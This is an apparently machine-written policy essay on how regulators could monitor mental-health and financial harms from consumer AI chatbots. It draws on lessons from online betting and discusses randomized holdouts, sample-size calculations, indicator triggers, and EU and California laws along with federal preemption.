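Italy suspended ChatGPT from the end of March 2023 until late April because of privacy concerns. The decision was probably unrelated to trends in Italians' mental health, which makes the suspension useful for research. But it lasted only about four weeks, when ChatGPT was a few months old. That is long enough to show what people lose in the first days without it, such as help with their work, but far too short to show effects on debt or friendships. People could also switch to another chatbot or disguise their location.

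Character.AI's ban on open-ended chats for minors has lasted much longer. Researchers could survey 17-year-olds and 18-year-olds before and after November 2025 and see whether the gap between them changed. Comparing countries would not work as well, because Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, reports that the ban started on the same date there. The age comparison is also limited, because some 17-year-olds lie about their age or use other apps, and few used Character.AI before the ban. If one in 20 did, a survey of all 17-year-olds would need 400 times as many people as a survey of users alone to detect the same effect on users.

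As with betting, researchers could compare states, here using the different dates on which corrective laws took effect. New York's law took effect eight weeks before California's, when most states had no similar law. The comparison fails if companies find it simpler to make the same changes everywhere.

Companies already make the cleanest comparisons when they give a new model to a random group of users and keep the old one for everyone else. The users don't choose their model, so differences between the kinds of people who use chatbots heavily and lightly can't explain a difference in outcomes between the groups. OpenAI made such a comparison in April 2025 and measured ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

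## What a monitoring system for consumer AI could take from the betting record

The randomized comparisons that AI companies already run could become the core of a monitoring system if companies also had to measure harm. Such a system could avoid much of the delay that occurred in detecting harm from online betting, but parts of it have to exist before a product launches.

### A baseline from before the launch

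Maryland was able to measure a rise in disordered gambling because it was already surveying residents when the betting apps arrived. It is too late to survey people before chatbots arrive, but they can still be surveyed before a large change to a chatbot. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI announced that advertisers would be able to place ads in ChatGPT across Europe (Vermeulen and Lemoine, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). Advertising can give a company a reason to keep people talking longer. Surveys of the same users before and after such a change could show whether they spend more time with the chatbot and less with other people.

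A monitoring system needs more than one measurement from before a product's release, because a single measurement can't show whether a problem was already growing. In Florida, requests for help with gambling rose for most of 2023, before the state's betting app returned. A regulator with only a figure from 2022 would have blamed the app for the whole increase.

### Staggered release and a worked example

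American states chose when to launch betting apps, so early states may have differed from late ones. A regulator could avoid this problem by having a company release a product in randomly chosen places first. But if few people use the product, comparing whole places still dilutes its effect on those who do.

Suppose a harm affects 1% of people a year, 5% of people use a new product, and using it raises a person's risk to 1.2%. The number of people a study needs in each of two equal groups is about

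16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the share harmed without the product and d is the difference between the groups. The 16 is a rounded value that gives the study an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant result (2 × 2.8² ≈ 16).

| Comparison | Harmed without the product | Harmed with it | Difference | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places without and with the product | 1.00% | 1.01% | 0.01 points | 15.8 million |
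| Equivalent non-users and users | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.2 points | 39,600 |

In both rows, the numerator is 16 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.1584. Dividing it by 0.0001² gives 15.8 million, and dividing it by 0.002² gives 39,600. Only four American states have at least 15.8 million residents. The 39,600 figure is slightly too low because it uses the 1% rate for both groups. Using the average of the two rates gives about 43,500.

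### Randomized holdouts

The table assumes an equivalent comparison group, and finding one is the main difficulty. People choose whether to use a chatbot, and those who do may already be lonelier or more anxious than everyone else. If their risk would have been 1.2% without the product, comparing them with ordinary non-users would show the same gap of 0.2 points even though the product did nothing. A larger sample would only make researchers more confident in the wrong answer. If healthier people sign up first, the comparison can instead hide a real harm.

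A randomized holdout solves this problem. The company gives most people access when they sign up and makes a small, randomly chosen group wait. Both groups wanted the product, so any later difference between them comes from the product or from chance. The holdout can also be smaller than in the table. When millions of people already have access, their rate of harm is known almost exactly, so the holdout needs only about half as many people, or 19,800. For a product with five million users, that is 0.4% of them.

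Holdouts have a weakness too, because people who have to wait for one chatbot can use another. If half of them turn to a rival that is just as risky, the difference falls to 0.1 points and the study needs four times as many people. Companies can partly avoid this problem by testing features they control, such as a voice, a long memory or notifications meant to bring the user back. Those tests would also be more useful to a regulator, which is more likely to restrict a feature than a whole service.

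A holdout also misses harm to people who never sign up. A chatbot that draws one student away from friends affects the friends as well. To measure such harms, researchers need to compare whole schools or towns, as the study of Facebook's rollout did with colleges, even though that requires a larger sample.

### Linking use to outcomes

Goss and Mangrum couldn't see which borrowers bet. A monitoring system could link use to outcomes without giving anyone access to conversations:

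1. The company sends an independent data body a list of everyone who signed up, marking each person as A or B to show the group but including no text from any chat.
2. The data body matches the list to credit or medical records.
3. Researchers receive the totals for each group. The data body withholds any total small enough to identify someone.

In the example above, with 39,600 people in each group, about 396 people in the holdout and 475 of the users would be harmed. The regulator needs only those two counts and the group sizes.

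American official records don't share an identity number, so a data body would have to match people by name, address and birth date, and it would make mistakes. A study could tolerate a tenth of the matches being wrong. At that rate, the measured difference between the groups would shrink by about a tenth, and the study would need nearly a quarter more people to detect it.

### Fast and slow indicators

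Betting deposits jumped within a month of launch, but that wasn't evidence of harm. Bankruptcies took about two years to rise. A monitoring system for consumer AI needs both fast and slow indicators, and it should use the fast ones mainly to decide where to look for harm.

The table gives one possible set for a chatbot. The triggers are only illustrations, since nobody yet knows which levels would be right.

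| Indicator | How often | Trigger | Response agreed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations that suggest delusions or suicidal planning, new version against old | daily during a release | a rise of a quarter, confirmed on new data | restore the old version |
| Share of users who spend over three hours a day | monthly | a doubling within a year | company gives the agency detailed usage data |
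| Loneliness and time spent with other people, users against holdout | every six months | a significant difference in two surveys | default time limits, which adults can change |
| Overdue debts, diagnoses and deaths, users against holdout | yearly | a significant difference at a strict threshold | agency must propose a rule or explain why not within 90 days |

The second indicator tracks heavy users because averages can conceal them, as they did in betting.

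Companies must also keep each indicator's definition stable. When a company changes one, as OpenAI does with its counts of troubling conversations, a regulator could require it to apply both the old and new definitions for several months.

### Repeated testing and false alarms

If a regulator checks ten indicators of a harmless product every month, about three of the 120 tests a year will wrongly point toward harm.

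One remedy is to divide the usual 5% threshold by 120, so that a result must be about 3.5 standard errors from zero instead of 1.96. The study then needs about 2.4 times as many people to keep the same chance of finding a real harm, which raises the 39,600 in the example to about 96,000.

Another remedy is to repeat the test on new data before acting. A false alarm has only a 2.5% chance of indicating harm again, so the three false alarms a year become roughly one every 13 years. But the second test can also miss a real harm. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting it, both will do so only 64% of the time. Repeating the test also takes as long as running it the first time. This is practical with company logs, which provide enough new data within days. Data on debts and deaths would take another year to collect, so a larger sample and a strict threshold make more sense for them.

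How many false alarms to accept depends on what the response costs. Let C be the cost of correcting a harmless product and H the cost of leaving a harmful one alone. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of harm is greater than

C ÷ (C + H).

If failing to correct a real harm is nine times as bad as making an unnecessary correction, the regulator should act once harm is more than 10% likely. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 50%.

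If five in every 100 updates to a chatbot are harmful, a single test with 80% power would catch four of them and wrongly flag two or three of the other 95, so about 63% of its alarms would be correct. That accuracy easily justifies restoring last week's version overnight, but it is weak support for banning a service that millions of people find useful.

Ohio's regulator followed roughly this logic when it accepted limited evidence for a ban on college player bets, which had little downside. Agreeing on the response in advance would make delay harder to defend, because people would argue about how much evidence is enough before anyone knew whom the evidence favored.

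### An agency with power, and rules that expire

No single agency could both see that bettors were falling behind on their debts and change the product. For consumer AI, one agency should receive the indicators, have the power to demand data and order a correction, and be required to explain publicly if it does nothing.

Regulators also need to check whether their corrections work, and sooner than Britain did with its credit card ban. A restriction on chatbots could expire after a fixed time unless the agency has published an evaluation and renewed it. The expiry date should depend on how long the harm takes to appear, since a review of American betting after one year would have missed the rise in bankruptcies.

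Expiry clauses are risky because a company that dislikes a rule can wait and lobby against its renewal. For a harm as serious as suicide, it would be safer to require a review but keep the rule in force until the agency decides otherwise.

### What the law already provides

Europe and California have passed laws that set up parts of such a system, but none of the four main ones combines data on use with data on outcomes.

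| Law | What it provides | When | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | monitoring and incident reports for "high-risk" systems | from December 2027 | most companion apps |
| EU Digital Services Act | researcher access to ChatGPT data | from January 2027 | outcomes, and perhaps ordinary chats |
| California SB 243 | yearly counts of referrals to crisis services | from July 2027 | number of users, and what happened to them |
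| California SB 53 | reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days | since January 2026 | nearly all harm to individual users |

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to monitor them after release and report serious incidents. The European Commission says one purpose of the reports is to detect risks early. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but in July the European Union postponed them because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the responsible authorities. According to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules now apply from December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products already covered by European safety law. The Commission has until September 2, 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans.

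A system counts as high-risk mainly because it is used in areas such as hiring or the administration of justice, so these duties usually wouldn't apply to an ordinary companion app. They also don't apply to a stand-alone system already on the market before December 2027 unless its provider then substantially modifies it, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). That exemption may not last long for chatbots, which change every few months.

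Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had a separate duty since August 2025 to report serious incidents, which can include a death linked to a chatbot. But loneliness and debt build up gradually, without an event that a company would recognize as an incident.

The AI Act is stronger on enforcement. Its AI Office, part of the Commission, has sole responsibility for AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can demand information, enter business premises, copy data and take a system off the market. If a national authority asks the office to look into one of these systems, the office has four months to say whether it will use its powers. No American agency has comparable authority over chatbots.

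On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. It was the first chatbot to receive such a designation. The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT had reported 159 million, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

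From January 2027, OpenAI must assess risks including those to minors and mental well-being, and pay for independent audits. Approved researchers can request internal data to study those risks, and others can still collect what is publicly accessible on the service. The Commission has already fined the social network X €120 million under the same law. Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA* describes how the Commission interpreted the duty to give researchers access in that case.

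It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. The 159 million people used its search function, but many conversations involve no search, and researchers need those conversations to study dependence or delusions. Vermeulen and Lemoine think that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess, but the Commission hasn't settled the point. Researchers would also have to obtain credit or medical records elsewhere, because the law gives them access only to the company's data.

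California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year. A referral from January 2026 will reach the state about 18 months later. The only other thing operators must report is their protocols. They don't have to report how many people used the product, so nobody can calculate a referral rate from the reports alone.

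A rise from 10,000 referrals to 20,000 could mean that distress had doubled, the number of users had doubled, or the company had got better at detecting distress. Calls to gambling hotlines were ambiguous in the same way. Operators must measure suicidal thoughts with "evidence-based methods", but Daily Journal notes that the law gives no guidance on which methods are suitable. Two companies could therefore report very different numbers for similar users.

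California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets much shorter reporting deadlines. The developer of a very large AI model must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include a loss of control over a model that results in injury or death, and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event of certain kinds. A teenager's suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot would almost certainly not qualify.

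The individual reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the public will see only anonymized totals, once a year from 2027. But the reporting law also requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of the models and developers it covers, which is a good example to follow for consumer products.

California has also divided monitoring among its agencies, much as states did with betting. Reports of crisis referrals go to the Office of Suicide Prevention, and reports of critical incidents go to the Office of Emergency Services. SB 243 doesn't give the Office of Suicide Prevention power to change a chatbot. An injured user has to sue, for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

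### Federal preemption

Federal law may limit what states can add. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard." In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement that would treat some state AI rules as overridden by federal law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these is a statute. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) argues that neither the president nor the commission has the authority to override state laws this way.

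Congress does have that authority, and several draft bills would use it. *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* (Law360) describes a bipartisan proposal to stop states from regulating the development of AI models for three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on companies, and let the federal government block unsafe models.

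The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill, would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers in three areas, including incident reporting. States could still protect minors and regulate the companies that deploy AI, so SB 243 would probably survive. But a company such as OpenAI both develops and deploys its chatbot, and courts would have to decide where one role ends and the other begins. On November 19, one of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, called for "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that protect people more than the federal law does.

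Supporters of a single national standard can make a good case on both monitoring and cost. If every state defines an incident differently, nobody can add up the reports, just as nobody can compare the states' surveys of problem gambling. A small company may also struggle to follow dozens of state laws, which a large one can hand to its lawyers. A national regulator can also correct a product in every state at once.

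Opponents of blocking state AI laws can argue that the whole record of research on betting apps depended on states adopting different policies. States have also acted before Congress on AI. Levy (2026), in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, reports that Congress had stalled by June while states passed more targeted laws, including rules on how chatbots interact with children.

Variation between states is less useful for studying AI than it was for betting, because states can differ only in their rules on chatbots, not in whether people have access to them. A federal law that required holdouts and common definitions would produce better evidence than 50 different state laws, but one that blocked state reporting without requiring either would leave researchers with less evidence than they have now. Floor preemption, in which federal law sets a minimum that states can exceed, seems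 the best compromise for monitoring because it could set a common format for reports and still let some states try stricter rules.

### Objections to early intervention

**Privacy.** People tell chatbots things they would not tell a doctor, and a government that can link chats to medical records could use that information against them. This is a strong reason to keep the text of conversations out of any routine system. The linking method described above needs only a list of names and two groups, but someone has to hold that list while matching it, and a thief or a prosecutor might want it. The data body should delete the list as soon as the totals are ready, and the law should forbid any other use.

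Asking each user for consent would protect privacy better, but it would leave out many of the people monitoring most needs to include, because someone hiding a problem is unlikely to volunteer their records. Giving notice and letting people opt out is a reasonable compromise for totals that contain no text. Research that involves reading conversations should require explicit consent.

A holdout makes people wait for something that might help them, and a slow release makes many more people wait. For a holdout, the tradeoff looks favorable. In the worked example, an extra risk of 0.2 percentage points among five million users would harm 10,000 additional people every year, and making 19,800 people wait for a year would probably reveal that harm. The same comparison would also measure benefits, which companies now mostly assert.

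The objection is stronger when the product meets an urgent need, such as support for someone in crisis who can't find a therapist. The company could exempt those users from the holdout or stop it early if the benefits were clear. The objection is also a good argument against holding back an entire product until evidence such as debts or diagnoses arrives. That could take years, and by then the company would have replaced the version under study. Keeping a permanent holdout for some features while selling the product to everyone else avoids most of that delay.

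**Regulatory capture.** An agency that depends on companies for data and expertise may come to share their view of the product. Large companies may welcome heavy reporting duties that smaller rivals can't afford. An AI regulator's budget should not rise with the time people spend on chatbots, because that would create the same kind of conflict of interest that betting taxes create for states. Small companies should face lighter reporting duties until their products reach many users.

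The agency could also err in the other direction, exaggerating harm to justify its existence. Publishing each group's totals on a fixed date would help prevent both errors, because outside researchers could quickly redo the arithmetic. A company could still influence which harms the agency chose to measure, so outside researchers should be able to add their own indicators.
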